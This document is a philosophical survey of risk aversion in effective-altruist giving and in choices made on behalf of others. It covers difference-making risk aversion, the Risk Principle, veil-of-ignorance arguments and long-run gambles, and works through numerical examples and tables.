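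Greaves and colleagues use the term "difference-making risk aversion" for the attitude that does support these donors. They measure the difference a person makes by how much better the outcome is than if she had done nothing. Caring about that difference is separate from wanting to be the one who does the good. In one of their examples, Jacinta jumps into a pond to save a child before a better-placed rescuer can, and by their measure she makes things worse.

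A donor who maximises expected value ranks her options the same way whether she looks at total value or at the difference she makes. The expected difference is the expected total minus the total she would expect if she did nothing, which is the same for all her options. A risk-averse donor who thinks in differences subtracts first, state by state, and then applies her risk aversion to the results, so it matters to her whether her gift does good in the states where the world would have done well anyway.

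### Swap and sweeten

Greaves and colleagues show the effect with a fair coin. The numbers are the total goodness of the world:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

If x is 0, A and B each give an even chance of 10 or 20, and they differ only in which side of the coin leads to which outcome. If x is positive, B stochastically dominates A, so anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B.

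The donor subtracts the top row, so A makes a difference of 10 whatever happens, and B makes a difference of 0 or 20 + x. If her utility is the square root of the difference, A is worth √10, or about 3.16, and B is worth half of √(20 + x), so she prefers A until x reaches 20. At x = 19 she chooses an even chance of a total outcome of 10 or 20 over an even chance of 10 or 39. Under REU with R(p) = p^1.5 she switches to B at a lower x, about 8.3, but any donor who is averse to risk in her own difference will choose A if x is small enough.

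A footnote in the working paper puts the square-root threshold at 2.5, which doesn't match the table. It does match a version Greaves presents in a talk, also called *On the desire to make a difference*, where B yields 10 + x on heads as well as 20 + x on tails. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, which requires only some positive x at which the donor prefers A.

The donor can resist the argument only by saying that it matters which side of the coin brings the better world, even when the chances are equal. Her reason would have to be that one side gives her more of the credit.

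### Rio and Renzo

The second objection involves two donors with the same attitude to risk. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing x lives, and a risky project, which has an equal chance of saving four lives or none. The two risky projects always have opposite results, so if both men choose the risky project, exactly four lives are saved.

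| Total lives saved | Rio chooses Safe | Rio chooses Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Renzo chooses Safe | 4 − 2x | 2 − x or 6 − x |
| Renzo chooses Risky | 2 − x or 6 − x | 4 |

With square-root utility, Risky is worth 0.5 × √4 = 1 to each of them and Safe is worth √(2 − x). Both therefore choose Safe whenever x is below 1. If x is 0.9, they save the equivalent of 2.2 lives in total, although they could have been certain of saving four.

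Talking to each other wouldn't help. Even if they agreed to both choose Risky, Rio would still prefer Safe, because his own difference is a gamble between 0 and 4 whatever Renzo does. Two people who were averse to risk in the total could also both end up choosing Safe when x is small, but talking would fix that, because each would want to choose Risky if he knew the other would.

Greaves and colleagues argue that truly benevolent people could not be trapped in this way if they agreed about the facts. This premise is open to doubt, and their own paper contains an awkward case for it. Hong is averse to risk in the total and Liu is not. With small numbers filled in, their choices produce these totals:

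| Lives saved (heads / tails) | Liu chooses A | Liu chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Hong chooses A | 50 / 150 | 1 / 201 |
| Hong chooses B | 98 / 98 | 49 / 149 |

If Hong's utility is the square root of the total, B is better for her whatever Liu does. B is also better for Liu whatever Hong does, since it always has the higher average. So both choose B and end up with 49 or 149, which is certain to be worse than the 50 or 150 they would get if both chose A. Neither cares about making a difference personally. Greaves and colleagues reply that perhaps benevolence requires one particular degree of risk aversion, or that the definition should exclude people whose degrees of risk aversion differ. Under the second reply, the collective objection would still apply to Rio and Renzo, who have identical attitudes, but it is less secure than the argument from dominance.

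### Unknown odds

A similar argument applies to donors who dislike unknown probabilities. Researchers have tested bednets in randomised trials, but nobody can run a trial on preventing extinction, so estimates of what a gift achieves there often rest on guesswork. (Asteroids are an exception, since there is better evidence about how often they strike.) This guesswork favours giving to health if Evie is averse to ambiguity about the difference she makes. Aversion to ambiguity about the total doesn't have the same effect, because the risk of extinction is already highly ambiguous and there is no reason to think her gift makes it more so.

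Two donors can again undermine each other's efforts. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone will draw a ball from each. Bussaba bets on black and Rochana on red, and each chooses which urn to bet on. A winning bet saves 10 lives on the known urn and 10 + x on the unknown one.

Suppose both donors think the chance of black in the unknown urn is between 40% and 60%, and both use maxmin expected utility. Each values the known urn at 5 lives and the unknown one at 0.4 × (10 + x), so each picks the known urn if x is below 2.5. One of them is bound to win, so if x is 2, they save exactly 10 lives, but they would have saved exactly 12 if both had picked the unknown urn.

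The first objection doesn't apply to a donor who is ambiguity-averse about the difference she makes but otherwise neutral about risk. In the standard models, she never prefers an option that is stochastically dominated under every probability distribution she considers possible. In the talk, Greaves accepts that this donor's attitude may be easier to defend than that of a risk-averse donor.

### A meaningful life, or a practical rule

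Greaves and colleagues suggest that these donors may want their own lives to be meaningful. If Evie spends her money on preventing extinction and nothing comes of it, her sacrifice may feel pointless, whereas saving a child would be something she had done with her life. This explains the donors' preferences well, but accepting it means conceding both objections, because it is no longer a claim about what is good for the world. Greaves and colleagues add that the wish may be self-defeating, because if Evie hoped to find meaning in benevolence, she can hardly find more by choosing the less benevolent option.

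People can also have this attitude about other people's giving. Suppose a philanthropist moves millions of dollars from fighting child malnutrition to improving conditions on insect farms, because she thinks there is a 1% chance that insects are sentient. People may object that she has almost certainly wasted the money, even though nothing about their own lives is at stake. Perhaps they care whether the whole community of donors makes a difference. If Rio and Renzo were averse to risk only in what they achieve together, they could agree on Risky and keep to it. Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should then include only those two and not everyone. Caring about what the group achieves also answers only the second objection, because a group can still choose A over B in the coin case.

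Other defenders appeal to the value of improvement. Many people think that a life that begins badly and ends well is better than one with the same happiness in the opposite order, so perhaps it is good in itself for things to get better. But improvement is a change over time, while the difference a donor makes is a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If a poor region grows rich without her help, things have improved but she has made no difference.

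A more modest defence treats difference-making as a practical guide. A donor can estimate what her gift to a malaria charity will add, but she has no idea how much good the world will contain in total. She might therefore aim to add something reliably, as a way of improving the total. This is dangerous in situations like the coin case, where B beats A because it does good when the world would otherwise be at its worst. By subtracting the good that would exist without her gift, the donor ignores how bad the world would otherwise be.

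One gift can't stochastically dominate another whose worst result is better if two conditions hold: what the donor's gift adds doesn't depend on how the rest of the world is going, and there is a limit to how badly the rest of the world could go. Funding bednets will often meet the first condition, at least roughly. The second is harder to guarantee, and without it a gamble with a higher average can sometimes dominate a safe gift. The rule also doesn't protect Rio and Renzo, because what goes wrong for them depends on each other's projects, not on the rest of the world.

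### Changing how the difference is measured

St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, is sympathetic to difference-making but objects to comparing everything with doing nothing. Suppose an act and doing nothing each have a 50% chance of causing a tornado through a chain of accidents, and the act would cause one exactly when doing nothing would not. A tornado is equally likely either way, but a donor who is averse to risk in the difference she makes will prefer to do nothing, because the tornado she might cause weighs more with her than the one she might prevent. Almost any act could have such remote effects, so this aversion may lead to paralysis. It can also count against persuading someone else to drop a risky project, because the persuader would make things worse if the project would have succeeded.

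One of St Jules's repairs is an S-shaped utility function, such as the arctangent, which flattens for large losses as well as large gains. Another is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before subtracting. In the coin case, doing nothing gives 0 and 10 after sorting, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 20 + x. Subtracting the outcomes of doing nothing leaves 10 and 10 for A, and 10 and 10 + x for B.

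St Jules does not apply these repairs to Rio and Renzo, but the calculation is short:

| | Tornado | Coin case: prefers B if | Rio and Renzo both choose Safe if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard view, square root for gains | Does nothing | x is above 20 | x is below 1 |
| Arctangent of the difference | Indifferent | Never | x is below 1.22 |
| Sorting, then square root | Indifferent | x is above 0 | x is below 1 |

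The arctangent removes the paralysis but makes the violation of dominance worse, because no gain on tails can make up for achieving nothing on heads. Measuring goodness in larger units reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Sorting eliminates the violation, but St Jules admits that it also gives up some of the appeal of difference-making, since the sorted figures are no longer differences that the donor would make in any actual state. They can also depend on the welfare of people whom her choice doesn't affect.

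A third repair compares every option with every other, so doing nothing has no special status. This could give Evie the opposite of the advice she was hoping for because, as St Jules notes, it can favour a one in a million chance of saving a million people over saving one person for certain, even though both save one person on average.

Sorting fails only in the Rio and Renzo case, and treating the donors as a group fails only in the coin case, so a donor could pass both tests by combining the two approaches. But she would then be judging the joint effect of everyone's giving, which is far more likely to prevent extinction than her $1,000 is. Her original reason for avoiding long shots is much weaker at that scale.

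### Hens, bednets and extinction

Laura Duffy's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, applies these attitudes to real causes. Duffy estimated what $1,000 achieves in several areas, including bednets, campaigns to get hens out of cages, better conditions for farmed shrimp, and work on extinction and other catastrophes. The estimates are in years of healthy human life, adjusted for the chance that an animal is sentient (about 90% for hens and 40% for shrimp). For bednets, the estimate is 19 years.

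The work on catastrophes is either risky or conservative. The risky project has the higher expected value, but it is less likely to have any effect, and it is less clear whether the effect would be good. The conservative project is more likely to help and less likely to backfire. Each has two versions, one with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and one with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

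Duffy models three kinds of aversion. The first, avoiding the worst, applies REU to eight possible states of the world, which differ in whether hens are suffering, whether shrimp are suffering, and whether a catastrophe destroys the value of the future. The second is difference-making risk aversion. Its main version, which Duffy designed with Hayley Clatterbuck, applies REU to the donor's own effect and credits a project only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The third, ambiguity aversion, gives extra weight to the more pessimistic estimates of a project's value. Duffy applies it both to the REU results and to a measure that credits a project for lowering the probability of catastrophe, whether or not one would have happened.

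The scores below are orders of magnitude, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of value per $1,000, and −3 means a loss of more than 1,000 units. The units differ between columns, so the scores are best compared within a column.

| | Expected value | Avoiding the worst | Avoiding the worst, high ambiguity aversion | Own difference, catastrophe prevented | Own difference, probability lowered, high ambiguity aversion |
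|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project, long effects | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 | −5 |
| Conservative project, long effects | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Risky project, shorter effects | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| Conservative project, shorter effects | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bednets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Work on catastrophes with long effects still ranks highest for someone who wants to avoid the worst. But for a donor who needs to have prevented a catastrophe herself, a level of risk aversion that Duffy calls moderate makes this work worse than doing nothing, because the projects can also raise the risk. Evie's gift could at worst be useless.

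This result doesn't require extreme risk aversion. Someone who needs at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up the certainty of saving 10 would reject all four projects. An expected value maximiser needs a 1% chance. With a power function, the 3% threshold corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3, which is milder than Pettigrew's 1.5.

If lowering the probability of catastrophe counts as making a difference, the conservative projects do well again, even with high ambiguity aversion. Their ranking therefore depends heavily on what a donor counts as a difference. Risk aversion also changes the ranking within global health. A campaign for road safety laws with a 24% chance of success has about the same expected value as bednets, but low to moderate aversion to having no impact cuts its value relative to bednets by at least half.

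Duffy says the figures depend on inputs that are often guesses, and the models cover small, one-off donations without diminishing returns. The good results for work on extinction under REU also depend on leaving out futures worse than extinction. In Pettigrew's model, the possibility of such futures reversed the ranking.

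## The leader of a roped climbing party: taking risks for other people

The donors in the previous cases relied on their own attitudes to risk, even when everyone's future was at stake. Pettigrew argues that other people's attitudes should count too, and begins with the example of a climbing party.

Eight climbers are roped together near the top of a snow-covered mountain. The next stretch is dangerous, and once they start up it they will hardly be able to climb back down. If the leader falls there, she will pull the others down with her and they will all be badly injured. The weather is changing, so she has to decide without consulting them. But she knows that all eight place the same value on reaching the summit, on a serious injury and on going down safely now, and that they agree about the odds. Under REU they can still disagree about what to do, and she knows that three would turn back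 and five would go on.

Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, against the wishes of the majority. If that is right, perhaps anyone whose choice could seriously harm other people should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them.

### The Risk Principle

Pettigrew adapts a rule from Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017). In Buchak's example, an acquaintance with a sore shoulder is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave him in moderate pain from a spasm or mild pain from a pulled muscle. He could reasonably choose either for himself, but Buchak argues that someone who doesn't know his attitude to risk should give him ice, and would deserve criticism for using heat even if the injury was a spasm. Heat would be acceptable only if a pulled muscle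 were very unlikely.

The Risk Principle says that when we choose for another person, we should use their attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most risk-avoidant attitude that is reasonable. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent, and so rational in the decision theorist's sense, but Buchak thinks she gives the worst case too much weight to be reasonable. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports that Buchak draws the line roughly at caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. R(0.5) is then 1/6, which for a power function means an exponent of about 2.6. With that exponent, Sheila would swap her even chance of 100 birds for a certain 17.

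Buchak treats unknown attitudes to risk differently from unknown tastes. If we are buying ice cream for someone and most people like chocolate, we can buy chocolate, even if a sizeable minority prefers vanilla. But if a sizeable minority would refuse a risk, we can't impose it on a stranger, even if most people would accept it. According to Buchak, we should choose what nobody could fault us for, and people can fault us for taking too much risk on their behalf in a way that they can't for guessing the wrong flavour.

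### Extra weight without a veto

Pettigrew finds the Risk Principle too strict. It would forbid us to take a risk for the acquaintance even if there were only a one in a million chance that he would refuse it. Some people reasonably think that nuclear power is too dangerous, but a government may still build reactors if the great majority disagrees.

Pettigrew's version therefore combines the attitudes to risk that the affected people have, or might have, and gives risk-averse attitudes more weight than their numbers or probabilities alone would. It applies only when someone could be harmed. So a traveller with a risk-averse companion may still book a holiday in Bucharest, which could be good or wonderful, instead of one in Budapest, which is sure to be very good.

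Pettigrew suggests, as an illustration, taking a weighted average of everyone's risk functions. Suppose the summit is worth 100, serious injury 0 and turning back 70, and the party has an 80% chance of reaching the top safely. The five bolder climbers are risk-neutral, so they value going on at 80. The other three use R(x) = x³ and value it at 51. Under a plain average of the eight risk functions, going on is worth about 69, so the leader turns back even though no one gets extra weight. If turning back were worth only 60, she would go on unless she gave each cautious climber nearly four times the weight of each bold one. The judgment that she should turn back may only show that strong aversion in a minority can outweigh a mild preference in the majority.

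### From climbers to future generations

Most of the people whom climate policy or work on extinction will affect don't exist yet, and we don't know their attitudes to risk. Buchak concludes that decisions that mainly affect a large group of future people should be very risk-avoidant. Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion from evidence that most people are risk-averse, as they probably will be in the future. Who will exist depends on how the future goes, but Pettigrew argues that if we would refuse a risk on behalf of each possible population, we should also refuse it when we don't know which one will exist.

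Pettigrew takes this to mean that, in the three-charity model, even a risk-neutral donor should probably support the Quiet End Foundation. Buchak's stricter rule gives that result if the limit of reasonable risk aversion is a power function with an exponent of 2.6. But the result is much harder to reach with Pettigrew's method of averaging risk functions, which has the same effect as averaging the REUs they produce. A gift to the Happy Future Fund raises REU by about 1,001 million units for risk-neutral people and lowers it by 8.9 million for people with an exponent of 1.5, so the gift remains worthwhile if risk-neutral people have more than about 0.9% of the total weight. If half the population were risk-neutral, each risk-averse person would have to count more than 110 times as much as each risk-neutral person to reverse the result. Raising the risk-averse group's exponent to 2.6 raises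 the threshold only to about 2.3%.

Other ways of combining attitudes give different answers. If half the population had an exponent of 1 and half had an exponent of 2, averaging the exponents would give 1.5 and favour the Quiet End Foundation. Pettigrew does not choose a method, so knowing that most people are risk-averse is not enough to decide what a donor should do for them.

### Consent instead of caution

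Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that we should defer to other people's attitudes to risk unless we are their elected representatives or legal proxies. They think a simpler principle explains the climbing case, namely that the leader should not expose people to a significant risk of harm without their consent.

This principle also covers cases that are awkward for Pettigrew. Suppose a patient has agreed to a risky operation that is beneficial on average, but her surgeon doesn't know her attitude to risk. Her consent makes the operation permissible, but Pettigrew's rule seems to forbid it because she may well be risk-averse. Most people also think it is fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Pettigrew has to limit the rule to harms to permit such gifts, while a principle about harm permits them without a special exception. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't claim that this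 duty exists, only that it explains common judgments more naturally.

Pettigrew could reply that the patient's agreement is good evidence of her attitude to risk. The consent explanation also fits poorly if the leader knows that all eight climbers would choose to go on, because going on then seems acceptable even though she hasn't asked them. If their known willingness counts as consent, their attitudes to risk matter, because their willingness depends on those attitudes.

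Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also question giving extra weight to caution. We could instead average all reasonable attitudes to risk, weighting them equally, or rank one act above another only when every reasonable attitude agrees. They point out that Buchak concedes that only our judgments about particular cases support favoring caution.

### When everyone prefers the same gamble

A more general problem arises when we choose for several people at once. In the working-paper version of the same article, Mogensen (2022) considers a choice between leaving two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, with 5 units of welfare each and flipping a coin to decide which of them gets 11 and which gets 0. If both use R(x) = x², each values the flip at 2.75, so both would rather keep the 5. But the flip raises total welfare from 10 to 11 however the coin lands.

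We can either add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then allow for risk in the totals, or work out each person's REU and then add those up. The flip wins by 11 to 10 under the first procedure, which Pettigrew uses, but loses by 10 to 5.5 under the second. The order makes no difference for expected value maximisers.

Someone who cares about equality might deny that 11 and 0 is a better outcome than 5 and 5. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give a case that avoids this dispute. Ann and Bob have the kind of preferences that Allais described, and a policy-maker has to choose between two policies. In the table, a small benefit is worth 10 and a large one 100:

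| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance | REU, R(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, Ann | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First policy, Bob | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Second policy, Ann | 100 | 0 | 10 | 9.81 |
| Second policy, Bob | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.004 |

Ann and Bob both prefer the first policy. But in every column the two policies produce the same pair of benefits and only swap who gets which, so an impartial policy-maker should consider them equally good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh say it would be hard to justify charging a third person anything to get the first policy. They conclude that people's attitudes to risk do not reflect what is in their best interest, which removes one reason for deferring to those attitudes. But impartiality could instead mean ignoring who has which prospects, rather than who ends up with which benefits. The two policies give Ann and Bob different prospects, so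 an impartial policy-maker would no longer have to consider the policies equally good.

A similar conflict arises when people differ in their attitudes to risk. In Pettigrew's example, Ann is risk-neutral and Bob is risk-averse, with an exponent of 1.4. One of them must face a coin flip between 12 and −8. If Ann faces it, Bob gets 0, and if Bob faces it, Ann gets 1. Ann values the flip at 2 and Bob values it at about −0.42, so both want Ann to face it. But total welfare is one unit higher if Bob faces it, whether the coin lands heads or tails. Pettigrew credits Simon Blessenohl with showing in 2020 that this kind of conflict can arise whenever two people rank two options in opposite ways, even if they disagree about probabilities rather than risk.

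Pettigrew doesn't think this counts against REU, because any plausible decision theory, including expected value, will override Ann and Bob if it ranks outcomes by total welfare.

Mogensen accepts that overriding Ann and Bob may be right, but denies that we can do so out of respect for their attitudes to risk. In a 2023 reply, Pettigrew argued that we have to justify only our choice of risk function to other people, because morality settles how to value the outcomes. But in the case with the two policies, every risk function ranks the policies equally when applied to the totals, so this defence would allow us to choose the policy that both Ann and Bob like less. Mogensen compares this to paternalism, since we would be acting for their sake but on our judgment instead of theirs. Respecting their attitudes means working out each person's REU first. A consequentialist can't do that consistently,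 because this method sometimes favours one option over another whose outcomes are at least as good in every state.

### When the choice changes who will exist

Both of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's child cases concern a parent whose decision affects what attitude to risk her child will have. In one, she can have a child in her turbulent twenties, who will have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and will grow up risk-averse. Or she can have a different child in her thirties, who is certain to have a satisfied life but will grow up risk-seeking. In the other, the child faces the same gamble wherever the family lives, but a suburb is slightly more pleasant and makes children risk-averse, while the city makes them risk-seeking. With illustrative numbers:

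| | By the risk-averse child's attitude, R(x) = x² | By the risk-seeking child's attitude, R(x) = √x |
|---|---|---|
| Child in her twenties (100 or −100) | −50 | 41 |
| Child in her thirties (20 for certain) | 20 | 20 |
| Suburb (105 or −95) | −45 | 46 |
| City (100 or −100) | −50 | 41 |

Whatever she does is wrong, because if she has the risk-averse child, that child's attitude implies that she should have waited, and if she waits and has the risk-seeking child, that child's attitude implies that she should not have waited.

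An obvious fix is to judge each option by the attitude of the child it would produce. In the first case, waiting then scores higher, 20 to −50. But the city also scores higher than the suburb, 41 to −45, although a child has the same chances in both places and a slightly worse life in the city whatever the outcome. The fix also requires the parent to use a different risk function for each option, which REU doesn't allow. These problems would be smaller if all possible future populations had nearly the same attitudes, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that the problems return even if the populations differ only in how risk-averse they are.

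Mogensen's difficulty remains even if everyone has the same attitude to risk. Someone who doesn't exist in one possible outcome has no level of welfare there, so she has no REU to include in the sum. If we left out everyone whose existence is uncertain, respect for attitudes to risk would have almost no bearing on the long-run future. Some philosophers treat non-existence as a welfare of zero, but Mogensen finds it incredible that people who don't exist have any level of welfare.

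A more promising method is to work out each person's REU on the assumption that a particular population exists, add these up for that population, and then apply REU to the sums. Mogensen tests it on a case with three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Does not exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, first option | 0 | 0 | Does not exist |
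| Csaba, second option | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second option differs from the first only by adding a life worth living in state 3, but with R(x) = x² the method gives it a lower value, 4.56 compared with 6.67. With Csaba added, states 2 and 3 contain the same people, so the method has to combine them. Afryea and Beom-seok then each face an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 2.5 to each, although their total is certain to be 10.

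Mogensen concludes that no known principle both works when the population varies and respects people's attitudes to risk when it is fixed, but this doesn't prove that none exists. The conclusion doesn't affect donors who are risk-averse themselves, since they can apply their own risk function to total welfare.

### Behind a veil of ignorance

Another approach is to ask what people would choose for society if they didn't know who they were. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both used such a veil of ignorance, and Buchak shows how much the choice depends on the decision rule people use behind it. Suppose one policy leaves 20% of people with a utility of 1, 50% with 4, 29% with 6 and 1% with 7, while another gives everyone 4.

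| Rule behind the veil | Unequal policy | Equal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi: expected utility | 4.01 | 4 |
| Buchak: REU, here with R(x) = x² | 3.10 | 4 |
| Rawls: maximin | 1 | 4 |

Harsanyi gives the chooser an equal chance of being anyone and has her maximise expected utility, so she ranks societies by average welfare. Rawls denies her any probabilities and has her consider only the worst position. Buchak keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but adds the Risk Principle. Under this principle, the chooser should use the most risk-avoidant reasonable attitude to risk, because nobody behind the veil knows her own. This gives a rank-weighted form of utilitarianism, in which everyone's welfare counts but that of the relatively worse off counts for more. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, calls Buchak's version of the equal-chance assumption untenable.

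Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, accepts the veil for the sake of argument and asks how to apply the rank-weighted view when a policy's results are uncertain. Suppose Cat and Dan both use R(x) = x², and two states are equally likely. With two people, the worse-off one gets three-quarters of the weight. We can weight the people within each state and then apply REU across states ("states first"), work out each person's REU and then weight the people ("people first"), or treat being Cat or Dan in either state as four equally likely possibilities ("veiled").

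| Option | State 1 (Cat, Dan) | State 2 (Cat, Dan) | REU (Cat, Dan) | States first | People first | Veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38, 26 | 32 | 29 | 30 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 39, 29 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 32 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32, 32 | 29 | 32 | 30 |
| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

If we take states first, C ranks above D, although Cat and Dan both prefer D. If we take people first, E ranks above D, although D has the better distribution in both states. Nebel argues that the veil supports the third method, because a chooser behind it knows neither who she is nor which state she is in. But that method ranks F above both C and E, even though both people prefer E to F, and C has a better distribution than F in each state by the rank-weighted view's own standard.

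Harsanyi's view avoids these conflicts because the order in which it takes averages does not change the result. Buchak's argument assumes a fixed population and no uncertainty about how a policy will turn out, so it does not cover Nebel's cases. It also does not cover a policy that changes the risk of extinction, because such a policy violates both assumptions.

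## One bet among many, and small bets in a very large world

People make thousands of risky choices, but each case so far has covered only one, as if the person would never face another. People may feel differently about a long run of gambles than about a single one. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, retells a well-known example from the economist Paul Samuelson. Samuelson offered a colleague a coin flip that would win the colleague $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such flips.

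Over a hundred flips, he loses money only if he wins 33 or fewer, and the chance of that is about 1 in 2,300. The average gain grows in proportion to the number of flips, from $50 for one flip to $5,000 for a hundred. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, grows only with the square root of the number of flips, from $150 to $1,500. Breaking even is therefore a third of a standard deviation below the average for one flip, but more than three standard deviations below it for a hundred.

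REU can explain both of the colleague's answers. With R(x) = x², a gamble is worth the average of the worse of two independent tries at it. For a single flip, the worse try is a loss three times in four, so the flip is worth −$25. For a long series of flips, even the worse of two tries at the whole series usually makes money.

| Flips | Average gain | Chance of losing money | REU, R(x) = x² | REU per flip |
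|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 50% | −$25 | −$25 |
| 10 | $500 | 17% | $236 | $24 |
| 100 | $5,000 | 0.04% | $4,155 | $42 |

(Thoma's figure of $4,004.56 for the hundred flips is slightly too low.) Someone with this risk function accepts any series of three or more flips.

The colleague's answers are harder to explain with a concave utility function. Suppose he would refuse a single flip at any level of wealth he might reach during the series. Then he would rather skip the last flip however the first 99 turn out, so he prefers 99 flips to 100. By the same reasoning he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. Samuelson concluded that his colleague's answers were inconsistent. An expected utility maximiser could give both answers only if becoming richer or poorer would change his mind about a single flip.

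The example separates local risk aversion, which is caution about one small gamble taken by itself, from global risk aversion, which is caution about everything taken together. The colleague is locally risk averse but has very little global risk aversion. Rabin's theorem rules out that combination if his caution comes only from a concave utility function and holds at every level of wealth.

### A lifetime as one decision

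Thoma thinks REU's success here leads to a problem, because nobody takes only one gamble. A commuter always arrives on time if she cycles, but if she takes the train she is sometimes late and sometimes early enough for coffee. If these outcomes matter to her as much as the dollars in Samuelson's bet, and R(x) = x², she will cycle when she plans two days at once and take the train when she plans three.

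She needs a way to decide how many days to consider. Thoma appeals to the view, common among decision theorists, that a rational choice should approximate the one a person would make if she considered everything relevant to it. For an REU maximiser, that includes every other risky choice in her life. If she is resolute, meaning that she keeps to her plan, she will treat each small gamble almost as an expected value maximiser would. She would then take the train, and the colleague would accept the single flip.

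A sophisticated chooser, who predicts her own later choices, can end up refusing every flip. She knows that she will refuse the hundredth, so the ninety-ninth is effectively her last, and she refuses that too. But Thoma points out that this reasoning works only if she knows which flip is the last, and in life people rarely know that. Defenders of REU could also let people group their choices however they like. Thoma objects that we could then predict little about what a person will do from her risk function, because she could accept every flip or none with the same function.

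Zhao makes a similar argument about moral choices in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. Suppose an official can respond to an epidemic with a measure that has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody, or with one that is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the 400. But if a hundred officials faced independent choices like this, always choosing the cautious measure would have only a 2.8% chance of saving at least as many people in total as always choosing the risky one. Nearly everyone would therefore want all the officials to take the risk, and Zhao concludes that each should.

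The gambles don't have to be identical, but Zhao's argument requires a long series of independent risks in which no single decision outweighs the rest. It also doesn't apply to people with extraordinary risk aversion, such as someone who would pay $50 to avoid a one in 10³⁰ chance of losing $100.

### How many bets are enough?

In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson accepts that long series push risk-averse people towards expected value, but argues that the exceptions are too important to ignore. One is that the series may have to be very long. Suppose $50 can either cure one person of blindness or pay for lobbying that has a 1% chance of curing 101. The lobbying cures slightly more people on average. With square-root utility, a donor must face this choice more than 2,540 times before she prefers lobbying every time, and with logarithmic utility at least 5,060 times.

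For REU with R(x) = x², Wilkinson puts the number at 11, but this is a mistake. After 11 attempts at lobbying there is still a 90% chance of having cured nobody. The correct number is about 320,000. It follows from a rough rule for comparing repeated gambles with repeated sure things under this risk function:

number of repetitions needed ≈ (σ / m)² / π

Here m is the gamble's advantage in expected value and σ is its standard deviation. For Samuelson's flip, this gives (150 / 50)² / π, or about 3. For the lobbying, m is 0.01 and σ is about 10, which gives about 320,000. Few donors make that many gifts, so the correction strengthens Wilkinson's case.

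High stakes are another exception. Suppose a person who uses R(x) = x² can have M units of value for certain or a 50% chance of 2.2 × M. By itself the gamble is worth only 0.55 × M to her, so she refuses. If she also expects to face 10,000 later coin flips between 0 and 2 units, she accepts when M is below about 30. Above that she still refuses, because the flips' combined standard deviation is only 100 units, too little to make her accept a much larger risk. Wilkinson's real-world examples of rare, momentous choices include President Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons. Sophisticated choosers also become cautious again near the end of their lives, when few gambles remain, for example when deciding where to leave their money.

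Wilkinson adds that people who want to stay cautious about everyday choices can do so by being more averse to risk than the simple examples suggest. A serious drawback is that the same attitude would make them extremely cautious about a large choice that comes only once.

### When a loss ends the series

The long-run argument applies poorly to extinction. Samuelson's colleague can keep betting after he loses a coin flip, but a civilisation can't make any more bets once it has lost everything.

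Suppose a civilisation chooses between two technologies in each of a hundred decades. The safe one adds 1 unit of value, while the risky one adds 2 units with 99% probability and otherwise causes extinction, after which no more value is added.

| | One decade | A hundred decades |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction with the risky technology | 1% | 63% |
| Expected value, risky / safe | 1.98 / 1 | 125.5 / 100 |
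| REU with R(x) = x², risky / safe | 1.96 / 1 | 85 / 100 |

A risk-averse chooser who considered only one decade would take the risk, but she would rather play safe a hundred times than take the risk a hundred times. Samuelson's colleague had the opposite preference. His chance of a loss fell with more flips, whereas the chance of extinction rises from 1% if the risk is taken for one decade to 63% if it is taken for a hundred. Even an expected value maximiser should play safe for roughly the first third of the period, when there is most to lose, and take the risk only afterwards.

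A donor may make many gifts in her life, but one that affects the chance of extinction can outweigh all the others. On Pettigrew's numbers, a large gift to the Happy Future Fund has such high stakes that her other gifts are too small to even out the risk.

Gifts that reduce extinction risk are not independent either. If the long future turns out to be miserable, every gift that helped humanity survive will have done harm. Zhao describes a version of Samuelson's bet with the same structure, where one coin flip settles all hundred bets, so the bettor either wins $20,000 or loses $10,000. No one who refused a single bet would accept this series. Long-run arguments therefore give Pettigrew's donor little reason to abandon her caution about the fate of the world.

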